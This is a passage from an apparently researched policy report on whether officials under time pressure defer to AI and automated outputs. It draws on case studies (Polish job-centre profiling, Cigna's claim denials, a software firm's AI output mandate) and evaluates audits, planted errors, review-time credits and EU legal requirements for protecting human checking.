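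Officials say they watch the tools closely. Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, compared the tools to someone who needs a designated driver after a night out, and said experts always validate the output. He was describing how the agency introduces its tools, at a time when most were pilots and the tests of outside models used only public data. That level of attention may be harder to maintain once reviewers are using AI on a real application with a deadline.

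Two rules from October 2026 could affect how NRC reviewers check applications, even if the agency never gives them another AI tool. One lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments, much as the patent office treats applications that a foreign office has already examined. Some of the nearly 140 public comments warned that the change could weaken independent review and that some of the military data might be secret. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule allows it "to forego an independent review", and it added a passage confirming that safety standards stay the same. Reviewers must therefore still check the reused material, but whether they have time to do so will depend on staffing.

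The other rule sets limits of 6, 12 or 18 months for contested hearings, in which members of the public and other parties challenge an application. Hearings will now start soon after the agency accepts a challenge, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The NRC's general counsel expects hearings to end at the same time as that review or earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This will save time, and reviewers may hear serious objections while they can still act on them. But a hearing that ends first can't examine the finished review. If a hurried reviewer later accepted a flawed AI summary, the challengers couldn't have questioned it at the hearing.

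### Documented and feared deference

The table separates what the sources establish from what critics fear, or what the pressures make plausible.

| Agency and tool | What is documented | What is feared |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office, unapproved chatbots | Some caseworkers used them in interviews and decision letters, against the rules | Caseworkers signed reasoning they hadn't checked |
| Home Office, interview summaries | Specialists failed 45 of 203 live summaries; the inbox for faults received seven reports in four months | Caseworkers read the summary in place of the transcript and repeat its errors |
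| Home Office, policy search | 38% of surveyed caseworkers had used it by August 2025; managers had raised targets in July | Caseworkers skip the full policy note, and managers count the minutes saved towards higher targets |
| FDA, Elsa | All staff can use it to draft and analyse; the agency had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and says that experts verify the tool's work | Reviewers accept its drafts in order to meet a decision date |
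| NRC, chatbot and pilots | Fixed deadlines came before the chatbot; experienced staff are leaving | New reviewers trust answers that a veteran would have questioned |

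## Measured review times, override rates and AI output mandates

A computer system can log how long an official spends on each case and whether she accepts the tool's answer. Unlike the asylum surveys, these logs don't depend on what caseworkers say about themselves, but they are easy to misread. Low override rates and short review times may mean that reviewers are deferring to the tool, but they may also mean that the tool is accurate or that the cases are easy.

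### Why an override rate needs an error rate

Suppose officials receive 1,000 recommendations from a tool and override 10 of them, a rate of 1 percent. If 100 of the recommendations were wrong, the officials accepted at least 90 errors, even if they used every override on a wrong one. In general

share of errors accepted ≥ 1 − (override rate ÷ error rate)

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Fewest errors accepted with 10 overrides |
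|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 10% | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| 20% | 200 | 190 (95%) |

An agency can't judge its reviewers from their override rate without an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Suppose officials override ten of 1,000 outputs, a rate of 1 percent. If the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, they accept at least 90 of its 100 errors, and 95 if half of the overrides fall on correct outputs. If the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, the same ten overrides could catch every error. If it is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, at least five of the overrides fall on correct outputs, so the officials are interfering too much and may be doing more harm than good.

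Review times are most informative when they are extremely short. If opening a file takes ten seconds and the log shows two, the official didn't read it, however accurate the tool was. Longer times are harder to interpret, because the official may have spent 20 minutes rewording a letter and none checking the recommendation. Averages also don't show how time was divided between cases. An average of ten minutes could mean ten minutes on every case, or one minute on half of them and 19 on the rest. In the second case, officials might have sensibly concentrated on hard cases, or they might have skipped half of their checks.

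### Polish clerks who rarely changed the computer's answer

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups with a computerised score. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, the software used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and the person's main obstacle to finding work, and gave each answer up to eight points. It placed about 2 percent of people in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the third group as formally excluded from most employment programmes, so a wrong score could deny someone training or a subsidised job.

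The ministry presented the score as advice, and clerks could override it. Early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Other researchers put the figure below 4 percent. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software prompted clerks for a justification only when they departed from its result, so agreeing with it was quicker and safer.

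This is unusually direct evidence that officials accepted automated results partly because they were short of time. But it is limited, because AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many clerks gave each reason or compare busy job centres with quiet ones. The scheme also used fixed scoring rules, not AI that writes or learns, and the clerks may have been short of time because of understaffing rather than an output target.

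Nobody can work out how many errors the clerks accepted, because there was no agreed right answer to compare with the score. The ministry had adjusted the scoring to divide the unemployed into groups of roughly fixed size, without estimating each person's chances of finding work. An override rate of 1 percent would have been harmless if the score had been nearly always right, but if 10 percent of people had been in the wrong group, at least nine in ten of them would have stayed there.

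Widespread confidence in the tool probably doesn't explain the low rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Job centres could have found the scores useless without thinking them inaccurate, but these answers suggest that many clerks accepted results they had little faith in.

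The logs may also have left out some of the clerks' disagreement with the score. HIIG describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final judge, some who used the score as one part of a wider assessment, and some who adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Clerks entered many of the answers themselves, and sometimes chose them to get a particular result. The question about obstacles to work, for example, had 22 possible answers. If a clerk picked a different one to move someone out of the third group, she had in effect overridden the score, but the system would have recorded that she accepted it.

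*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish caseworkers oversaw the algorithm, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped their oversight. More time might therefore have helped caseworkers less than expected if they still had to justify every disagreement with the algorithm and worry about their supervisors.

The scheme ended for other reasons. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap the scheme by December 2019.

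### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published internal records from Cigna, one of the largest insurers, about a system called PXDX that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna covers the test or procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a company doctor for denial.

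Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed denials in batches and that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the records are accurate, the doctors weren't checking the system's output independently. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. That makes the denials a clear case of deference, but doesn't show how many were wrong. ProPublica describes one patient whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. An outside reviewer later judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

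Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The company didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

Cigna's doctors cleared PXDX cases quickly mainly because the company had designed the process so that they didn't need to open the file. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims were worth. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, but the published records don't show a required number or a penalty for missing it.

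Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without examining them either. In 2014, it was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate, 19 out of 20 errors would go undetected. A low appeal rate would then be poor evidence that decisions are accurate, just as a low override rate is.

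Courts haven't yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Patients sued in July 2023, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) they accuse Cigna of denying claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed but dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three of the six lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

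By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other customers as a class. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

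### A software company that told its engineers to double their output

The best direct evidence about targets raised because of AI comes from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year by adopting AI. He chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

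*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main estimates are based on the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted one of the main AI tools and 113 didn't. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each adopter's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months.

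| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By April 2026, developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI's share of that rise is less certain. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that adopting AI and using it more led a given developer to produce 1.46 times as many pull requests. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimate average increases of roughly 14 and 18 percent, but neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

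The paper describes its results as an upper envelope, meaning close to the most a company could expect. The company studied was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on coding tools, and had many new code repositories. In repositories created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12 percent, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The mandate is a clear example of a manager raising a target because of AI, but not of the ratchet effect. The chief technology officer based the target on expected future savings, and He and colleagues don't report a further increase when output grew. The announcement seems to have had little effect by itself. Output among all developers rose by about 10 percent after the mandate, and the larger gains came after each person began to use AI.

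### What happened to review

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number without a human comment quadrupled, and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The total amount of careful review didn't collapse, but reviewers had far too little capacity to extend it to the additional work. The capacity condition in the theory section predicts this result when cases grow faster than reviewers' hours.

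Approving a change without comment doesn't prove deference, since the reviewer may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. There is also some evidence that reviewers weren't particularly trusting of AI. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other work by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to a decision. They were just as likely to receive a human review. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to each change overall, but slightly more to AI-written code than to the rest.

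AI replaced human checking mostly through the company's own review process. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Among changes that still received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, but its official measure, merged pull requests, didn't reflect this.

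The target probably encouraged this, because it gave engineers credit for writing changes and none for reviewing them. But the study covers one company, so it can't separate the target's effect on review from the effect of AI itself. A similar company with the same tools and no target might also have run short of reviewers.

### Whether quality held

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo a bad change, fell slightly. The merge rate also changed little, although the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reviewers may have rejected more work, or developers may have abandoned more AI drafts.

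A flat revert rate is weak evidence that quality held, because a developer reverts a fault only after someone notices it:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone finds and undoes it

If 4 percent of changes have a serious fault and developers revert half of those, the revert rate is 2 percent. The rate stays the same if the share of faulty changes doubles to 8 percent and developers revert only a quarter of them. Less human review could both raise the share of faulty changes and lower the fraction of them that developers revert.

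The researchers also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes soon had to repair them. In the following week or two, these developers opened more pull requests of every kind, but were no more likely to be fixing bugs than adding features. This is reassuring, though the data don't show whether a fix concerned the same code. The researchers also estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. It's unclear from the company's records whether developers were clearing old bugs or creating new ones.

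The evidence makes a dramatic collapse unlikely, since customers would probably notice if the product kept breaking, whoever had reviewed it. The evidence is much weaker on security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out these problems.

### Where the saved time went

The same records roughly show how developers used the time that AI saved. The average developer was active on 15.2 days in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Developers therefore used most of the gain to produce more each day, and seem to have worked slightly longer. Nothing in the review figures suggests that they spent much of the time checking more carefully.

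These figures come from timestamps on developers' work, which are better than people's estimates of their own time. But someone who produces more changes leaves more timestamps, so the records probably exaggerate any increase in hours. They also miss meetings, design work and reading. He et al. cite earlier studies in which developers with AI shifted effort toward writing code, and a public-sector study that found no significant change in productivity. Developers in a workplace with no target to double output might well use the time differently.

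Most claims about time savings don't show how the saved time was used. The Home Office's estimate of 23 minutes saved per asylum case, for example, doesn't show what caseworkers did with those minutes, and it leaves out any time later lost to errors. In Lijo's experiment with a language model, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but later lost an average of 135 minutes, based on the times given in the prompt. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a missed error led to a loss of less than about 95 minutes.

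### How closely these cases resemble official examination

The Polish clerks are the closest match to patent examiners, because they were public officials who decided what individuals could receive, and they had too little time and a computed answer already on the screen. But a clerk could often judge a profile from one interview, whereas finding an error in an AI search can take a patent examiner hours and require skills that the clerk didn't need.

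Like patent examiners, Cigna's doctors decided individual cases against a technical standard. But Cigna saved money when they refused a claim, whereas a patent office doesn't have to pay anyone when it grants a patent. Cigna's records show how brief review can become when an organisation wants it to be, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen at an agency whose managers want careful decisions but also have a backlog.

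Like an agency, the software company had a numerical target, more work and too few reviewers. But its engineers could undo a mistake in minutes, and running the code often exposes a faulty change. A wrongly granted patent may go unnoticed for years, and cancelling it can require a legal challenge. A flat rate of cancelled patents would therefore be even weaker evidence of quality than a flat revert rate.

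The company could also leave about a third of its changes without any human review. The patent office couldn't openly do the same, because it has promised that examiners will still make their own decisions. If its workload doubled but its examiners' hours didn't, an examiner would still sign every decision, so the loss of checking would be harder to see than at the software company.

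## Ways to protect time for checking, and what they cost

An examiner needs both time to check an AI output and a reason to spend that time on checking. If an agency allows two extra hours per case but never looks at how she uses them, she can skip the check and get ahead of her target. Most agencies would therefore need to protect the time and make skipped checks easier to notice.

### Targets, credits, caps and pauses

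The simplest time rule is to base targets on the time a tool saves after subtracting the time spent checking its output. In the theory section's example, that means allowing 11 hours per case instead of the 9 implied by the gross saving, which cuts output by 18 percent. To find the right figure, the agency has to time cases in which it knows the examiner checked. It could ask a small group to check every output and record their times, instead of averaging everyone's. It would have to repeat this whenever the tool changed much.

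A time allowance that is fair on average can still penalise an examiner for rejecting an AI's output. Suppose a case takes 11 hours if she checks the AI's draft and accepts it, but 16 if she rejects it and does the work herself. If she is allowed 11 hours per case, each rejection puts her 5 hours behind, so she has a reason to accept a draft she doubts. Crediting her with 5 hours for each rejection removes that reason. If she rejects one draft in ten, the credit adds half an hour, or about 4.5 percent, to the average allowance per case.

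An 8-hour credit would gain the examiner 3 hours each time she rejected a good draft, so supervisors would have to check a sample of rejections. The credit should also be automatic, since patent examiners seem reluctant to ask for extra time.

Capping caseloads is a blunter way to protect time for checking. In the earlier example, ten examiners could properly review 49 of the 60 cases that arrived each fortnight. If the agency capped their caseload at 49, the backlog would grow by 11 cases a fortnight, or 286 a year, until it hired more examiners or received fewer applications. A cap also doesn't stop an examiner from reviewing her smaller caseload carelessly.

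Airports limit the time spent on a task rather than the number of cases. The European Union allows screeners to inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The limit is meant to keep performance from declining, but researchers know little about how performance changes over a session, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical. This example shows that regulators can impose a time limit even without good evidence for the exact number of minutes.

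These rules do little for a drug reviewer with one large application and a fixed decision date. Her agency could pause the deadline when she disputes an AI output. If reviewers disputed the output in 5 percent of cases and each dispute added ten working days, the average delay would be only half a day, but a few applicants would bear all of it. Managers about to miss a deadline might also invent a dispute, so the agency would need to limit each pause and publish how often it used them. There seem to be no trials of such pauses, or of time credits for rejected AI outputs, so the case for both depends on the incentives they create.

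### Auditing whether examiners checked

When more time is available, an agency can use random audits to make skipping a check riskier. In the theory section's example, an examiner with a 6 percent chance of detection checks only if she would lose more than 1,040 hours for missing an error. The threshold is so high partly because most unchecked outputs are correct, so an auditor who looks only for errors usually finds nothing wrong.

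An auditor could instead look at whether the examiner checked the output. Suppose the office audits 5 percent of accepted outputs and can always tell when she skipped a five-hour check. A penalty of 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 hours is then enough to cancel the expected gain from skipping it, and that figure doesn't rise as the tool gets more accurate. If the office audits 20 percent of accepted outputs, 25 hours is enough.

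An auditor can't always tell whether an examiner has checked the AI's work. Software can record that she opened a document but not that she read it, and she may start opening documents just for the record. A note on what she compared would be harder to fake, although a generative tool could write that too. A 20-minute conversation about the case would probably reveal more. If the office held one for 5 percent of cases, it would take the examiner and the auditor an average of about one minute each per case decided.

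Repeating the whole examination takes far more time. At 14 hours each, full audits of 5 percent of cases would add 0.7 hours to the average case. The office still needs some full audits, because an error that both the examiner and the tool missed won't show up in the examiner's notes. Supervisors' time limits how many audits are possible, as the patent office found when it dropped its extra reviews of senior examiners after seven months.

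### Fake guns in real baggage

An agency can also plant errors and see who catches them. Airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a fake. If it was, she has to inspect the bag again without the fake image.

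Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport. The system had shown about 1.2 million fake threats to 728 screeners, with a target rate of 2.9 percent of bags. The researchers compared screeners' TIP scores with their results in covert tests, in which recruits tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in baggage. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. That would be the difference between a 79 percent chance of passing and a chance of about 85 percent.

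TIP therefore measures something real, but we can't tell from the study whether it makes screeners better at finding threats, because every screener used it. The share of fake threats they caught rose over the four years, perhaps because they became more skilled or perhaps because they learned to recognise the images. They also caught more of the fakes than of the real items, and screeners in earlier research cited by Buser and colleagues judged about a third of TIP images unrealistic.

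The evidence that planted threats improve detection comes mostly from laboratory work on rare events. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45 percent of threats when there were only two in two hours, but 25 percent when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, offers an easier remedy. It reports that people respond faster when targets are rare and miss many of them, but that the misses are easy to reduce if people can correct their answers. An office could perhaps get some of this benefit by letting examiners withdraw a decision within a few hours of signing it.

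Planting too many threats causes a different problem. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study in which people searching simulated baggage raised more false alarms when 98 percent of bags contained a threat. No airport would plant that many, but an examiner who expects frequent planted errors may start rejecting good outputs.

### Planting errors in an examiner's work

A patent office could plant an error by, for example, removing the best document from an examiner's list of search results. The office knows which document is missing, so it notices whenever she fails to find it. Suppose it does this in 2 percent of cases and her check would catch 80 percent of the planted errors. With the other numbers from the checking rule unchanged, the penalty needed to get her to check falls from 1,040 hours to about 240. If the tool's own error rate then drops from 10 percent to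 1 percent, the penalty rises only to about 300 hours, compared with 10,400 without planted errors. Planting errors could therefore largely solve the problem that examiners have less reason to check a more accurate tool.

But the office couldn't fairly penalize anyone 240 hours for one miss, because even an examiner who always checked would miss one planted error in five. It would have to judge her on many planted errors, and she doesn't handle enough cases to see that many. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed roughly 100 fake threats for a minimally reliable score, and often about 200 for a score reliable enough to affect her career. An examiner who issues 133 office actions a year, with planted errors in 2.9 percent of them, would see about four a year. She would need 26 years to reach 100.

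Planted errors would work much better for judging a system than for judging a person. A thousand such examiners would see nearly 4,000 planted errors a year, enough for the office to find out whether checking was worse in some technologies, at some grades or near the end of the fortnight. The office could also show each examiner what she had missed, without penalizing her.

The office would have to put the missing document back before issuing any decision, since a planted error left in the file could harm a real applicant. Staff would also have to invent realistic errors. If each one took three hours to prepare and correct, planting them in 2 percent of cases would add an average of 3.6 minutes per case.

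Two weaknesses of the airport system would also matter in an office. A screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake, and an examiner could likewise assume an AI output is correct after learning that it has no planted error. The airport's records also didn't show how often screeners raised false alarms. An agency that counts only the errors examiners catch will reward suspicion, so it should also count how often they reject outputs it knows are right.

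### Warning people, or making them responsible

Telling examiners to be careful is much cheaper than any of these measures. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, nine-tenths of them full-time students. Each participant played a recruiter and chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with at most ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants scored too high despite lacking an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the dashboard hadn't recognised a degree title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

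Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should verify the ratings. Another group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Group | People | Detailed profile pages opened, first job | Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | Correct choices out of 5, first and second job |
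|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 28 | 8.3 | 15 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warned of errors | 33 | 15.2 | 32 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Made responsible | 32 | 10.5 | 18 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

The warned group checked significantly more than the basic group on 4 of 18 measures. The responsible group didn't check significantly more, even though its members said they felt more responsible. Neither group chose significantly more of the right applicants. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did. A warning that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could do harm.

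For the second job, the only significant increases in checking were in the use of chatbot transcripts, which couldn't reveal the planted errors. Going by the published averages, the warned group also spent no more time than the basic group on profiles and transcripts combined. Participants had a fixed time limit, so the warning may have changed where they looked without adding any time for checking. An examiner with a tight target would also have trouble finding extra time to check.

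The choices may have been too easy for the experiment to detect a benefit, because every group averaged more than four correct out of five. The researchers also excluded four people who were unusually quick at both jobs, and who may have relied on the dashboard most. Participants who looked at more profiles tended to choose better applicants, so checking probably helped, though careful people might have chosen better anyway.

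Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did better when they had to answer for how they made a decision, but not when they had to answer only for the result. If that explains why the responsibility message failed, it is another reason to audit whether examiners checked rather than punish the errors they missed. However, in earlier flight simulations, making people responsible for their overall performance reduced automation bias. People who had seen a system fail during training also relied on it less later, so Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate errors into AI tools and pointing them out when users overlook them.

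### Judging first, and explaining agreement

An agency can also have examiners record their own views before they see the AI output. This may make them less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, though in the experiments described earlier it took longer and helped some people much more than others. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people who studied job applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first.

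Before reading the tool's output, a patent examiner could spend 15 minutes writing down what she thinks the invention is and where she expects to find the closest prior art. She can't do a complete search just for comparison, but these notes would take less than 2 percent of a 14-hour case. The office could then see how often she changed her mind after reading the output. A very hurried examiner might write something vague and wait for the tool, so the office would need to read some of the notes.

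Rules on giving reasons can also encourage officials to agree with the computer. Polish job-centre clerks had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with it. If they had needed a reason either way, agreeing would no longer have been the easier choice. But under such a rule, officials would spend nearly all their explanation time on agreements. If they accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes ten minutes, they spend 165 hours explaining agreements and less than two explaining disagreements.

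Most of the 990 explanations would probably become stock phrases, and officials could ask an AI tool to write them. The responsible group in the recruitment experiment also expected to explain its choices and still didn't check significantly more. It might work better to ask officials for reasons in a random tenth of cases, after they have decided but before the decision goes out. That would take about 17 hours per 1,000 cases, and officials wouldn't know in advance which decisions they'd have to explain.

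### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but its main oversight rules, in *Article 14*, don't mention review time. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The design must also help users stay alert to automation bias. A supplier can meet that requirement with a good interface and a warning, even if the agency that buys the system gives its staff only two minutes per case.

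Article 14 comes closest to protecting time for checking in its rule on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This roughly doubles the time spent checking, but European or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

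Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, agencies that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That support arguably includes enough time to read the file, but an agency could reply that the same article preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". Neither article sets a minimum review time or limits output targets. Article 26 does require agencies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help auditors find implausibly fast approvals.

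The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An examiner's target is part of that context, and her employer, not the supplier, sets it.

Most of these duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by certain product-safety laws. Annex III includes benefits and asylum but not patent examination. High-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the duties take effect must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

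European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might claim that an examiner's signature is enough to satisfy this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data-protection supervisor, describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, not a formality. It advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". This is more direct than anything in the two articles of the AI Act, but the paper says it offers no legal interpretation, so a caseworker couldn't use it to refuse an impossible target.

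### Where to spend 100 hours of checking

The main argument against all these measures is that delay harms claimants and patients too. At 11 hours a case, an agency that spends 100 hours on extra checks every fortnight finishes about nine fewer cases in that time. If it has no spare capacity, its queue grows by about nine cases each fortnight. As the theory section showed, hurried checks can also increase the number of errors.

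This is a strong argument against giving every case a quick check, but a much weaker one against checking a few cases properly. In an example with invented figures, a tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases, 6 of them in the 20 cases that the agency considers riskiest. The agency can spend one hour on every case or five hours on each of those 20. The example uses Lijo's search formula from the theory section, with an average of 2.5 hours to find an error. It also assumes that reviewers wrongly overturn 5 percent of correct outputs when they have one hour per case and 2 percent when they have five.

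| | One hour on all 100 cases | Five hours on the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the checked cases | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of finding each error | 33% | 86% |
| Errors caught | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Errors left in all 100 cases | 11.2 | 5.1 |

Checking every output quickly leaves more errors than not checking, while spending the same hours on the riskiest fifth roughly halves the number of errors. Here even a useless risk ranking would be better than checking everything quickly, because reviewers would turn fewer correct outputs into wrong ones. If quick checks introduced no errors, the riskiest fifth would have to contain at least 38 percent of the errors for checking only that fifth to catch more of them.

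An agency therefore needs a reasonably good way to predict errors. The tool's confidence score isn't enough, since the tool may be wrong even when the score is high. A patent office could select for extra checking inventions whose novelty is in the drawings, claims that the applicant has heavily rewritten, and cases where the examiner's first judgement differs from the tool's result. It should also give priority to cases where an error would do the most harm. The office would then have to allow for the extra five hours in its targets, or examiners would fall behind whenever they received one of these cases.

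The agency should also check some cases at random. If it spends 90 hours on 18 of the riskiest cases and 10 hours on two others chosen at random, it catches about 4.8 errors instead of 5.2. In return, it can eventually discover whether its ranking has stopped working, and no examiner can be sure that a low-risk case will go unchecked.

Selective checking is harder to defend when each person has a right to individual consideration. British asylum caseworkers, for example, have to read all of a claimant's evidence. In the European Union, a decision that nobody had meaningfully reviewed might count as solely automated. An asylum or benefits agency could reduce the problem by fully checking every proposed refusal and using selective checks only for approvals. If the agency refused many claims, this would take much longer than checking one case in five. A patent office would have to check approvals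 more thoroughly, because a wrongly granted patent harms competitors who had no part in the case.
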